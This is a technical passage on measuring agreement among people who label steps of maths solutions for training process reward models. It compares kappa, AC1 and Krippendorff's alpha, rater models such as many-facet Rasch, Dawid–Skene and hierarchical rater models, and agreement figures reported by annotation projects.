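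Kappa has a real drawback, however, which is that it doesn't measure the labellers' skill alone. Suppose two labellers each have a miss rate of 20% (the share of wrong steps they pass) and a false alarm rate of 3% (the share of correct steps they flag), and make their errors independently. If $p$ is now the share of steps that are wrong, $m$ the miss rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $q$ the share of steps each labeller flags, then

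$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)(1-m-f)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

The same two people then get very different results on different material:

| | 50% of steps wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| AC1 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on flagged steps | 77% | 48% | 19% |
| Agreement on passed steps | 84% | 96% | 97% |

AC1 also depends on how common errors are, but it rises as errors become rarer, while kappa falls. Neither coefficient allows a fair comparison between labellers of grade-school solutions with few errors and labellers of Olympiad solutions with many. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a reply to Gwet that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. The fall in kappa from 0.61 to 0.16 reflects a real change in the labels.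 When only 1% of steps are wrong, most flags in this example are false alarms, even though the labellers are as careful as before.

### Agreement on each category

The last two rows of the table give agreement separately for each category. If both labellers assign a category to the same $a$ steps, and one uses it $b$ times in total and the other $c$ times, their agreement on it is $2a/(b+c)$. For Ann and Ben's original labels, this is 40% for flagged steps and 97% for passed steps. These two numbers are easier to interpret than a single coefficient. The 40% matters more because step labels exist mainly to find errors. Neither number is corrected for chance, so interpreting them requires knowing the share of flagged steps. Agreement of 40% is impressive if random flagging would give 5%, but poor if it would give 50%.

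Even these numbers leave out which labeller is stricter. Suppose Ann flags 80 steps and Ben flags 20, all of them among Ann's 80. Agreement is again 94%, agreement on flagged steps is again 40%, and kappa is 0.38 instead of 0.37. In the original example Ann and Ben were equally strict and disagreed in both directions, but here every disagreement comes from Ann's greater severity. Alpha, which pools their labels, stays at 0.37. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes alpha for two labellers as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but the two coefficients diverge when one labeller flags more than the other.)

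For this reason Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of counts alongside any coefficient. For two labellers and two categories, the table has four numbers, from which readers can compute every measure discussed so far. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a large difference in strictness, hidden by similar correlations, among 12 language models that graded Brazilian school essays. The models' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation is designed to be unaffected by such gaps. Kappa is affected by them, but its value doesn't show which labeller is stricter.

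### Comparing first-error labels

A first-error label gives the position of the first wrong step in a solution, or "none", so researchers can compare two labels in several ways. Suppose Ann and Ben look for the first error in five solutions of ten steps each.

| Solution | Ann's first error | Ben's first error | Steps apart | Agree on whether there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |
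| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 | yes |
| D | 8 | none | 3 | no |
| E | none | none | 0 | yes |

The labellers choose exactly the same label for 40% of the solutions, their labels are within one step of each other for 60%, and they agree on whether there is an error for 80%.

Exact location suits a benchmark like ProcessBench, where a model has to name the right step. It is a demanding standard, and it is harder to meet in longer solutions. Two people who each pick a step at random match 33% of the time in a three-step solution and 10% of the time in a ten-step one. Exact matching also treats solutions B and C the same, although the labellers may have noticed the same mistake in B and almost certainly didn't in C.

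Agreement measures based on distance give partial credit when two labellers choose nearby steps. James describes several such measures for annotators who divide a text into segments. A first-error label similarly divides a solution into two parts, with the second starting at the error. Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit, and the *krippendorffsalpha* software package (Hughes, 2021) lets users supply their own distance function.

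"None" has no position, so the table treats it as step 11, just past the end. The distance is then the number of steps that would get different labels under DeepMind's rule, which marks every step from the first error on as incorrect. This is a sensible measure for training data labelled that way, but a poor one for checking whether solutions are sound, because it puts an error in the last step only one step away from no error.

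When labellers know the final answer, their agreement on whether a solution contains an error can look much better than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions have a wrong final answer, and both labellers report an error in all 50 because a wrong answer implies one. Of the 50 solutions with a right answer, each labeller reports an error in five, but only one solution is flagged by both. Kappa is 0.84 for the whole set but only 0.11 for the solutions with a right answer, the only ones where the labellers had to judge for themselves whether there was an error. Pooling easy and hard problems can also inflate kappa. If two labellers each flag 2% of the steps in an easy set and 50% in a hard set of the same size, entirely at random within each set, kappa is zero in each set but 0.30 when the sets are combined.

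### Steps that only one person labelled

When labellers stop at the first error they find, many steps get one label or none. In solution C, Ann labels two steps and stops, while Ben labels nine, so only the first two steps can be compared. Across the five solutions, 28 steps have labels from both Ann and Ben, who agree on 25 of them, or 89%. If the project fills in the later steps by DeepMind's rule, they agree on 39 of 50, or 78%. Filling in these steps changes neither their judgements nor their 40% exact agreement on first errors.

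Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated on data with gaps, but that doesn't guarantee the right answer for the whole set. A step with a single label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Rao and Callison-Burch note that dropping unlabelled cases gives the right answer for the whole set only if the gaps are unrelated to how people would have judged those cases, after accounting for the items' known features. They were writing about models that decline to judge an item, but the same condition applies to step labels. Labelling that stops at the first error clearly violates it, because the missing steps all come late in solutions that a labeller considers flawed, and many of them build on a false statement.

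Dropping these steps also distorts the comparison between labellers. Ben flags three steps in the five solutions, but two come after Ann has stopped. Among the 28 steps with two labels, Ann has four flags and Ben has one, which makes Ben look far more lenient than he is. A project can avoid this by counting each solution as one item and comparing first-error positions. To measure agreement on the later steps, the project would still need to have them labelled.

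### Steps from the same solution

Any agreement figure from a sample needs a margin of error, and the usual formulas assume that the items are independent. Steps from the same solution are not independent, because a labeller who misreads the problem may misjudge several steps in a row, and under DeepMind's rule a single difference of opinion affects many labels. Solution C alone accounts for seven of the 11 mismatched labels in the five solutions.

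A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. The variance of an average over steps grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of steps in each solution and $\rho$ is the correlation between steps in the same solution. If Ann and Ben's 1,000 steps come from 100 solutions of ten steps and $\rho$ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the sample has as much information as about 360 independent steps.

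The usual formula gives the labellers' kappa of 0.37 a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.49. That interval is already wide because the labellers flagged only 80 of the 1,000 steps between them. If the factor of 2.8 also applies to kappa, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.58, which is too wide to distinguish poor agreement from reasonably good agreement.

The project can compute an interval for kappa without knowing $\rho$. It draws 100 solutions at random from its 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all the labels in each one, and computes kappa. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend this approach, known as a cluster bootstrap, for scoring rubrics in which one item gets many judgements, and Sunkavalli resampled whole essays in the same way. If several solutions answer the same problem, resampling problems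 is safer, since a labeller who misunderstands a problem may misjudge all its solutions. Either way, the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of material, not from the choice of labellers. Two other people might agree much more or much less than Ann and Ben.

### What agreement leaves open

None of the formulas takes into account whether a step is actually correct, so very different levels of accuracy can produce the same table. Suppose the only wrong steps are the 80 that Ann, Ben or both flagged. Each of them then missed 30 of 80 errors, a miss rate of 38%, and raised no false alarms. Suppose instead that only the 20 steps they both flagged are wrong. Then neither missed anything, and each raised false alarms on 3% of the correct steps. To improve the labels, Ann and Ben would need to be stricter in the first case and more lenient in the second, but no one could tell from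 the agreement figures which case applies.

When two labellers make the same error, it counts as agreement, so the 920 steps that both passed may include errors that both missed. A labeller who labels the same steps twice can also make the same errors both times. Sunkavalli's language models gave very consistent scores after at most two gradings per essay. But on three of four sets of English essays, they predicted a trained person's scores less accurately than a second trained person did.

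Resnick, Kong and colleagues show in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that a benchmark can give misleading scores even when agreement between its labellers is above the usual thresholds. If 90% of the labels are right, a model that matches 90% of them could be right every time, or it could be right only 80% of the time because it repeats all the labellers' mistakes and makes as many of its own.

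The cause of a disagreement is also hard to identify. On the 60 steps where Ann and Ben differ, the instructions may allow either label, one labeller may be stricter than the other, or one or both may have been careless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* treats the first case as a property of the rating task, not a mistake by the rater. Separating these causes takes additional data, such as labels from the same person on another day or under different instructions.

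The cause of disagreement affects how useful labels are for training. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a model would learn from a set of labels. Models could still learn from very noisy labels when the disagreements were random, but had trouble learning even from highly consistent labels when the few disagreements followed a pattern. A PRM could therefore learn more from labels with a kappa of 0.5 and random errors than from labels with a kappa of 0.8 on which one strict labeller always rejects the same kind of step.

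## Statistical models of ordered labels and of labellers

Exam boards have long had examiners who mark more strictly than their colleagues, and psychometricians built statistical models to deal with this. These models estimate the quality of each piece of work and the strictness of each examiner, whereas an agreement coefficient summarises a whole table of marks in one number. With step labels, such a model could show whether one labeller flags more steps than another because she is stricter or because the solutions she was given are worse.

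### Placing steps on a line

Most of these models build on the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers. It places people and questions on one scale. The log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a wrong one) equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends models of this family for testing AI systems, with the AI system as the test-taker. For step labels, the step takes the test-taker's place, and its position on the scale, $\theta$, is its quality.

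Negative, neutral and positive need two boundaries on this line. In the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, boundary $b_k$ separates all labels below $k$ from label $k$ and everything above it:

$$P(\text{label } k \text{ or higher}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

The number $a$ sets how sharply the label depends on quality. The partial credit model, from Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, compares only neighbouring labels. If $P_k$ is the probability of label $k$, then

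$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta-\tau_k$$

The threshold $\tau_k$ is the quality at which labels $k-1$ and $k$ are equally likely, which makes it a different kind of boundary from the one in Samejima's graded response model. Suppose both models have boundaries at −1 and +1, with $a = 1$. A step of quality −1 then has a 50% chance of a negative label in the graded response model. In the partial credit model, it has a 47% chance of a negative label, 47% of a neutral one and 6% of a positive one. So thresholds estimated with one model can't be used in the other.

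David Andrich's 1978 rating scale model is for questionnaires in which people answer several questions on the same scale. It lets the questions differ in difficulty but gives them all the same set of spacings between thresholds, while the partial credit model gives each question its own set, as the Winsteps software manual explains on its page *Partial Credit model*. Most step-labelling projects ask only one question about each step, and in that case the two models are equivalent, according to Linacre's *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*.

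### A term for the labeller

The same author's many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, adds the person who gives the rating. For step $n$ and labeller $j$,

$$\log\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n-\rho_j-\tau_k$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the labeller's severity. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1 and a step has quality 1.5. For a lenient labeller with severity −0.5, the log-odds of neutral against negative are 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, and those of positive against neutral are 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. The probabilities of negative, neutral and positive are therefore in the ratio $1 : e^3 : e^4$, or about 1 to 20 to 55. For a severe labeller with severity +1, the same two log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5.

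| Labeller | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (severity −0.5) | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Severe (severity +1) | 12% | 55% | 33% |

These two people would give the step the same label only 39% of the time, even though in the model they have the same view of its quality. The effect on training depends on how the developer treats neutral labels. If neutral counts as correct, the lenient labeller calls the step correct 99% of the time and the severe one 88%. If it counts as incorrect, the figures are 72% and 33%.

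Differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement here. Two people who both had a severity of −0.5 would still give the same label on only 59% of steps like this one, because each label is partly random in the model.

The model measures severity only relative to other labellers. Adding 1 to every step's quality and 1 to every labeller's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts have to choose a zero point, often by setting average severity to zero. If everyone on a project is too lenient by the same amount, the severity estimates are the same as they would be for a well-calibrated group.

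### Avoiding or overusing the middle

Some labellers choose the middle of the scale to be safe, which is called central tendency. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives each labeller separate thresholds and measures how far apart they are. Labellers whose thresholds are farther apart use the middle more. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but its index of central tendency is correct. For a step of quality 1.5, a labeller of average severity chooses neutral 37% of the time with thresholds at −1 and +1, and 61% of the time with thresholds at −2 and +2.

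With only three labels, central tendency is hard to tell apart from a different view of what the labels mean. Suppose a labeller is stricter than average about errors but more generous about what counts as progress. The threshold between negative and neutral moves up, say from −1 to 0, and the one between neutral and positive moves down from +1 to 0. For a step of quality 0, the chances of a negative label and of a positive label each rise from 21% to 33%. The model would estimate average severity and a tendency to avoid the middle category, even though this labeller is strict about whether a step contains an error, which matters most for a PRM.

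### Do the three labels form one scale?

All the models so far assume that a single quality moves a step from negative to neutral and then from neutral to positive. But PRM800K's neutral label mostly means "correct but unhelpful", so a step must be correct to be rated above negative and also useful to be rated above neutral. For example, a prime factorisation of 20! with one exponent copied wrongly is false but nearly solves the problem, while the remark that 20! has 19 digits is true but useless. The scale ranks the remark above the factorisation. This ranking is reasonable for finding errors, but it doesn't mean that the two steps differ in the amount of some common quality.

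The first threshold depends on how labellers judge usefulness as well as correctness, so the two thresholds cannot be read as the difficulty of being correct and the difficulty of also being useful. People have similarly taken the thresholds for test questions as the difficulties of successive stages of a solution, a reading that Verhelst and Verstralen reject in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*. Suppose labellers accept 80% of some kind of step as correct and find half of those useful. The labels are then 20% negative, 40% neutral and 40% positive, and the log-odds of neutral against negative are 0.69. If the labellers instead call only a quarter of the correct steps useful, neutral rises to 60% and the log-odds to 1.10. The first threshold has fallen by 0.41 without any change in how the labellers judge correctness.

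A common check is whether the estimated thresholds are in the intended order. If the first were +1 and the second −1, neutral would not be the most likely label at any level of quality. At quality 0, the probabilities would be 42% negative, 16% neutral and 42% positive. Andrich takes disordered thresholds as evidence that the categories do not represent increasing levels of quality, and therefore that scoring them 0, 1 and 2 is unjustified.

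For step labels, the result of this check depends largely on how often labellers choose neutral, so it can fail when the categories are in order and pass when neutral is assigned at random. Labellers might judge every step on a single scale of quality and reserve neutral for a narrow band in the middle. A graded response model with boundaries at −0.2 and +0.2 describes such labellers, and it gives a step of quality 0 a 10% chance of neutral and a 45% chance of each other label. To produce those percentages, the partial credit model needs thresholds of about +1.5 and −1.5, which are badly disordered even though the categories are in order. If labellers instead chose neutral at random for half of all steps, neutral would be common at every level of quality and the thresholds would probably be in order.

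A better test is to drop the assumption of order and see whether the fit improves. R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model, from 1972, gives each label its own slope:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_0} = s_k\theta + c_k$$

The partial credit model is the special case in which the slopes for negative, neutral and positive are 0, 1 and 2. Keeping 0 and 2 for the outer labels and estimating the neutral slope adds one parameter. If twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, the evenly spaced scale fits significantly worse. (Steps from the same solution are not independent, so a real analysis would need a stricter threshold or a bootstrap over solutions.)

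If the estimated slope $s_1$ were near 2, the shared quality would hardly distinguish neutral from positive, because the log-odds between them change by only $(2-s_1)\theta$. A negative slope, or one above 2, would mean that neutral does not lie between the other two labels. A value between 1 and 2 seems most likely, because under OpenAI's definitions neutral and positive steps are both supposed to be correct.

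Even a slope of exactly 1 would not prove that there is only one quality, because truth and usefulness often go together and a single line can fit their mixture fairly well. The direct test is to ask labellers two questions and check whether one quality predicts both answers.

Researchers who use three-way labels have found ways around the problem. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) converts PRM800K's labels into separate yes-or-no labels for mathematical accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, and overall correctness. PRM800K's negative label does not contain enough information for this conversion. The "correctness" label also requires that a step contribute optimally to the solution, so it still mixes truth with progress. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that the scoring rules for VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning about images, exclude neutral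 steps. This avoids placing them on a scale, but it also removes some of the steps that people find hardest to classify.

### Error rates in place of severity

An alternative is to estimate, without using a scale, how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published such a model in 1979. In their model, each step has one true class, which nobody observes, and each labeller has a confusion matrix that gives the probability of each label for each true class. With two classes, the matrix is just a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

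If $\pi_c$ is the share of steps in class $c$, and $C^{(j)}_{c\ell}$ is the probability that labeller $j$ gives label $\ell$ to a step of that class, then

$$P(\text{class } c \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_c \prod_j C^{(j)}_{c\,\ell_j}$$

Suppose 10% of steps are wrong. Ann misses 10% of wrong steps and flags 1% of correct ones, while Ben and a third labeller, Cara, each miss 60% and flag 3%. Ann flags a step and the other two pass it. The product for "wrong" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.032, and the product for "correct" is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.0085. The step therefore has a 79% chance of being wrong, although a majority vote would pass it.

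In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so the usual algorithm starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and calculates the class probabilities for every step. It then re-estimates the matrices as if those probabilities were right, and repeats both calculations until the estimates barely change. *BayesPath* (2026), a paper on AI systems that read pathology slides, uses an adapted version in which a single model labels each slide several times from different views.

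Two labellers are too few for this to work from labels alone. A two-by-two table of their labels contains three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of wrong steps, two miss rates and two false alarm rates. This is why Ann and Ben's table in the previous section was compatible with such different levels of accuracy. Three labellers give seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough if they all do better than chance.

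A project with only two labellers needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models, using 400 human gold labels to set the starting values and prior distributions that favoured accurate labelling. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) also puts a prior distribution on each row of the confusion matrix, which keeps the estimates for a labeller with few labels from becoming extreme.

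Dawid and Skene's model needs no ordered scale, so it can handle a neutral label that is neither better nor worse than another. But it assumes that each step has one true class, which is false when the instructions allow two labels for a step. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this situation rating indeterminacy. The model also assumes that a labeller has the same error rates on every step of a class, so it treats a missing minus sign and a subtle gap in a counting argument as equally hard to spot.

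*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes models that relax the last assumption. In the simplest model, the log-odds that a labeller is right equal the labeller's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the right answer is unknown. A labeller of ability 2 would be right 88% of the time on a step of difficulty 0 but 27% of the time on a step of difficulty 3. A labeller of ability 4 would be right 73% of the time on the harder step.

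This lets the model favour a minority label. If labellers who do well on other steps reject a step that weaker labellers accept, the step is most likely wrong and hard to judge. Zhuang and colleagues report a similar signal in a reading-comprehension benchmark, where weaker AI systems were more likely than stronger ones to be scored as correct on a question with an annotation error. The signal disappears if the best labellers make the same mistake as everyone else.

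### When several people label the same step

Suppose a developer has five labels on each of ten steps and wants to estimate how good the whole solution or the solver is. A Rasch model with one quality for the solution treats the 50 labels as independent evidence. With enough labellers, the estimate's margin of error would shrink to almost nothing, even though ten steps provide only limited evidence about a solver.

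The hierarchical rater model, which Richard Patz and colleagues published in 2002 for educational tests, avoids this by working in two stages. The solution's quality determines an ideal label for each step, usually through a partial credit model. Each labeller then reports the ideal label with some bias and some inconsistency:

$$P(\text{label } k \mid \text{ideal label } \xi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\xi-\phi_j)^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right)$$

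Negative, neutral and positive labels count as 0, 1 and 2. A negative bias $\phi_j$ means a severe labeller, and a larger $\psi_j$ means a less consistent one. A labeller with a bias of −0.3 and an inconsistency of 0.5 labels a step whose ideal label is positive as positive 69% of the time, neutral 31% and negative less than 1%. Adding labellers makes a step's ideal label more certain. Once the ideal labels are known, only adding steps can make the solution's quality much more certain.

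The ideal label also suits PRM training better than a position on a continuous scale, because PRMs train on categories. But a model with ideal labels is more complicated, and those labels come from the same people whose errors the model is meant to correct.

| | Many-facet Rasch | Dawid–Skene | Hierarchical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each step | Position on a scale of quality | Probability of each true class | Ideal label |
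| Estimate for each labeller | Severity, sometimes also thresholds | Confusion matrix (six free numbers with three labels) | Bias and inconsistency |
| Uses the order of the labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labels on one step are independent, given | The quality | The true class | The ideal label |
| Data needed | Labellers linked through shared steps | At least three labellers per step on many steps, or outside information | Several labels per step and several steps per solution |
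| A wrong step that everyone accepts | High quality | Correct | Positive |

The last row describes the most serious of the three limitations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. For 70 of these, each labeller has an independent 10% chance of missing the error. The other 30 contain persuasive errors, which labellers flag only 2% of the time, the same rate at which they flag correct steps. The true miss rate is about 36%, but the labels follow the same pattern as if 70 steps were wrong and 930 were correct, so the Dawid–Skene model will estimate a miss rate of 10%. Adding labellers would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. The model will classify the steps with persuasive errors as correct, with high confidence.

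None of the three models suits first-error labels without changes. They assume that labels on different steps are independent once the model has accounted for quality or class, but under DeepMind's rule one judgement fixes all the later labels. A model could in principle treat the position of the first error as the true class, but a ten-step solution has eleven possible answers, including "none". Each labeller's confusion matrix would need 110 free parameters, and a different set for each other solution length.

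A simpler model treats each step up to the stopping point as a separate yes-or-no judgement and needs only two numbers per labeller, a false alarm rate and a miss rate. If these are 3% and 20%, and the first error is in step 8, the labeller has a $0.97^7 \times 0.8$, or 65%, chance of stopping at the right place and a 19% chance of stopping earlier, at a correct step. The model still assumes that mistakes are independent.

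### Rater models in AI evaluation

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings to summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Each rating included scores from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. For summaries that at least two people had rated, weighted kappa was between 0.31 and 0.50.

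Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale and stood out clearly from the rest. No one could have identified this rater from an agreement coefficient. Adjusting for the raters also changed the ranking of the sources. On raw averages, T5, a conventionally trained model, ranked above the models trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two of the human-feedback models ranked first and second, above T5 and the summaries written by people.

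The diagnosis of individual raters is more convincing than the new ranking. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a lenient rater raised every source's average by a similar amount, and correcting for leniency should have changed the order very little. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each source, because they could not estimate a single model with source as a term. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, and they do not explain what links theirs, so some of the change in ranking may come from mismatched zero points. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

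In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) also tested the order of the categories. They took 5,990 social media comments from a collection of 50,070 that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, and had nine language models answer the same questions. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.

The response options for sentiment and respect worked as intended for the language models, but the thresholds between options were in no sensible order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Measuring agreement would not have revealed this, since Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.76 on the violence question. One plausible reason for the disorder is that intermediate answers are rare when the question is whether a comment calls for mass killing, so it may reflect narrow response categories rather than a confused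 scale.

The human ratings had a similar problem. To get a well-behaved scale, the analysts merged response options on eight of the ten questions, reducing five of those to two options. One of the five asked whether the comment was hate speech and allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". The "unclear" option resembles a neutral step label in that both can collect cases that don't lie halfway between the other two options. A proper test of step labels might well end with two categories too.

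Sachdeva and Boudol's results are also evidence against summarising a rater by a single severity. Of 90 combinations of language model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Asking the questions in reverse order made four of the language models significantly more reluctant to choose a more hateful response, changing the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Sunkavalli found that language models grading English essays were harsher towards better essays in two of four sets, harsher towards worse essays in one, and showed no such pattern in the other. People may be more consistent than language models, but a labeller who is out of practice in number theory could easily be severe only on number theory.

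Correcting for average severity therefore removes only part of the error. When Sunkavalli subtracted each language model's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160 on a 1,000-point scale. Most of the error was specific to particular essays, so a single severity term cannot remove it.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked at what remains after such corrections. They took 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, and had 17 small language models rate the same summaries. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the machine ratings, then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each aspect departed from the corresponding Rasch model's predictions. Large departures suggest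 that the summary is hard to judge on that aspect.

For the human raters, the prediction error was about 0.9 points on the five-point scale even after the statistical model accounted for severity. How hard a case was for people was almost unrelated to how hard it was for language models, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Comparing only the three human experts with the seven largest models raised the correlation for estimated quality from 0.37 to 0.69, but left the one for difficulty at 0.09. The true relationship for difficulty is probably somewhat stronger, because each case had so few human ratings that the difficulty estimates are noisy. The study provides no evidence on category order, because its estimation procedure forced the thresholds to be in order.

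People and language models differed most on consistency, which is whether the source article supports the summary's claims. Of the four aspects, consistency is the most similar to checking a reasoning step. Cong and colleagues classed 75% of consistency judgements as hard for the language models and 51% as hard for people.

### The missing study of step labels

No published study appears to have fitted any of these models to human step labels. The closest is *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking AI answers to questions about animal health. Annotators rated how much harm each claim in an answer could do, which resembles judging a solution one step at a time. The study fitted a partial credit model that treated claims as test-takers and annotators as questions, so each annotator had a separate set of thresholds. The thresholds were in order for all annotators but one. The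 ratings fitted the model well enough to suggest that annotators differed mostly in severity, and that these differences were stable. The method corrects for them when it combines the ratings.

That is encouraging for step labels, but potential harm is a matter of degree, unlike correctness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) would be a closer match to step correctness. It treats each label as a noisy reading of a true one and divides labelling errors among the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the labelling. The approach is demonstrated on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, which is a small reasoning step but lacks the chain of earlier steps that makes solutions difficult to label.

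Some training rewards already use the idea behind these models. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each criterion in a marking rubric as a test question with its own difficulty, and estimates the quality of a whole response from the criteria it meets. Work on step labels has so far used simpler measures. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on reward models for biological reasoning, scores the reliability of a machine-made step label partly by one minus the variance of several machine labellers' votes. A unanimous vote scores 1 and an even split scores 0.75. The formula ignores differences in how strict or accurate the labellers are, and it gives the highest score to the label of a wrong step that all the labellers accept.

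## Agreement reported by annotation projects

Most projects that collect step labels publish one or two figures for how well their labellers agreed. The chance-corrected figures range from 0.34 to 0.998. Differences in how carefully the labellers worked probably explain only part of that spread. Much of it depends on the kinds of errors in the material and on what each project removed before calculating agreement.

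PRM800K's quality checks compared labellers with trusted answers, not with one another, so anyone estimating how consistent its labellers were has to look at smaller projects.

### Mistakes that anyone can check

The highest agreement figures come from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. The dataset contains step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to puzzles that involve sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, making simple deductions and doing arithmetic. At least three people without special expertise read each solution and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for deduction and 0.998 for tracking objects.

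In a typical mistake, the model drops one of four words halfway through sorting them. People can see this without training, and nobody would dispute it. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because the mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, so their figures show how labellers perform when the instructions require almost no judgement.

Labellers agreed about as well on long solutions as on short ones. Word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps and arithmetic solutions 5.0, yet alpha was nearly the same for both. Labellers also found mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. Of the 300 deduction solutions, 255 had a wrong answer, but 294 were labelled as having a mistake, including at least 39 of the 45 with a right answer. Alpha across the deduction solutions was still 0.996.

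The arithmetic labels show that annotators can agree almost perfectly and still share errors. The final answer was wrong in 255 solutions, but the labels marked a mistake in only 238 solutions overall, so at least 17 solutions reached a wrong answer without any step that the majority considered wrong. Some of these may be right answers in an unexpected format, because the checking script required an exact match. In the others, the majority must have missed a mistake.

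### The same pool of labellers on two kinds of solution

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions to grade-school maths problems for which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake. The 21 people who got at least three right became the labellers. For 20% of the training problems, two labellers labelled each solution. The researchers then dropped four labellers who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, which removed about a fifth of the data. Among the remaining labellers, the two who labelled the same solution chose the same first mistake, or both chose "none", 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915.

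Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that dropping labellers for low agreement and then measuring agreement on the same data biases the result upwards. They expect the bias to be small because the labellers fell into two fairly distinct groups. That is a reasonable argument for treating 92% as the agreement rate among the labellers who stayed.

Agreement must have been below 92% before the project dropped the four labellers. If the project paired labellers at random and the four wrote 21% of the labels, 38% of the pairs included at least one of them ($1-0.79^2$). With at most 75% agreement in those pairs and 92% in the rest, overall agreement was at most about 86%. The researchers checked the disputed cases and found that the four had usually made real errors, so dropping them probably improved the labels. But another project that screens labellers only with the same entrance test shouldn't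 expect 92% agreement.

Labellers from the same pool also judged whether solutions in the evaluation contained any mistake. All of these solutions had a right final answer. Agreement was 87%, but kappa was just 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear-cut mistake, while mistakes in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

The two kappas make the difference in agreement look larger than it is. Together with the percentages, they imply chance agreement of roughly 6% in the training task, where labellers could choose among many steps, and 80% in the evaluation, where they marked most solutions as correct. Agreement was still lower in the evaluation (87%) than in the training task (92%), which is unexpected because two people should find it easier to agree on whether there is a mistake than on exactly where it is.

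### Agreement of 92% with a coefficient of 0.09

The evaluation covered ten models. For each one, Uesato and colleagues give the share of solutions that both raters flagged and the share that at least one flagged. They don't convert these into coefficients for the separate models, but the calculation is short. Call the two shares $b$ and $e$. The raters disagree on $e-b$ of the solutions, and on average each flags a share $p=(b+e)/2$. Chance-corrected agreement is then

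$$1-\frac{e-b}{2p(1-p)}$$

For the outcome-trained model, the shares were 0.6% and 8.3%, so the raters agreed on 92.3% of solutions. But $p$ is only 4.45%, so chance alone would give 91.5% agreement, and the coefficient is 0.09. For another model, the shares were 7.9% and 31.7%. Agreement was lower, at 76%, but the coefficient is 0.25 because the raters marked errors more often, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

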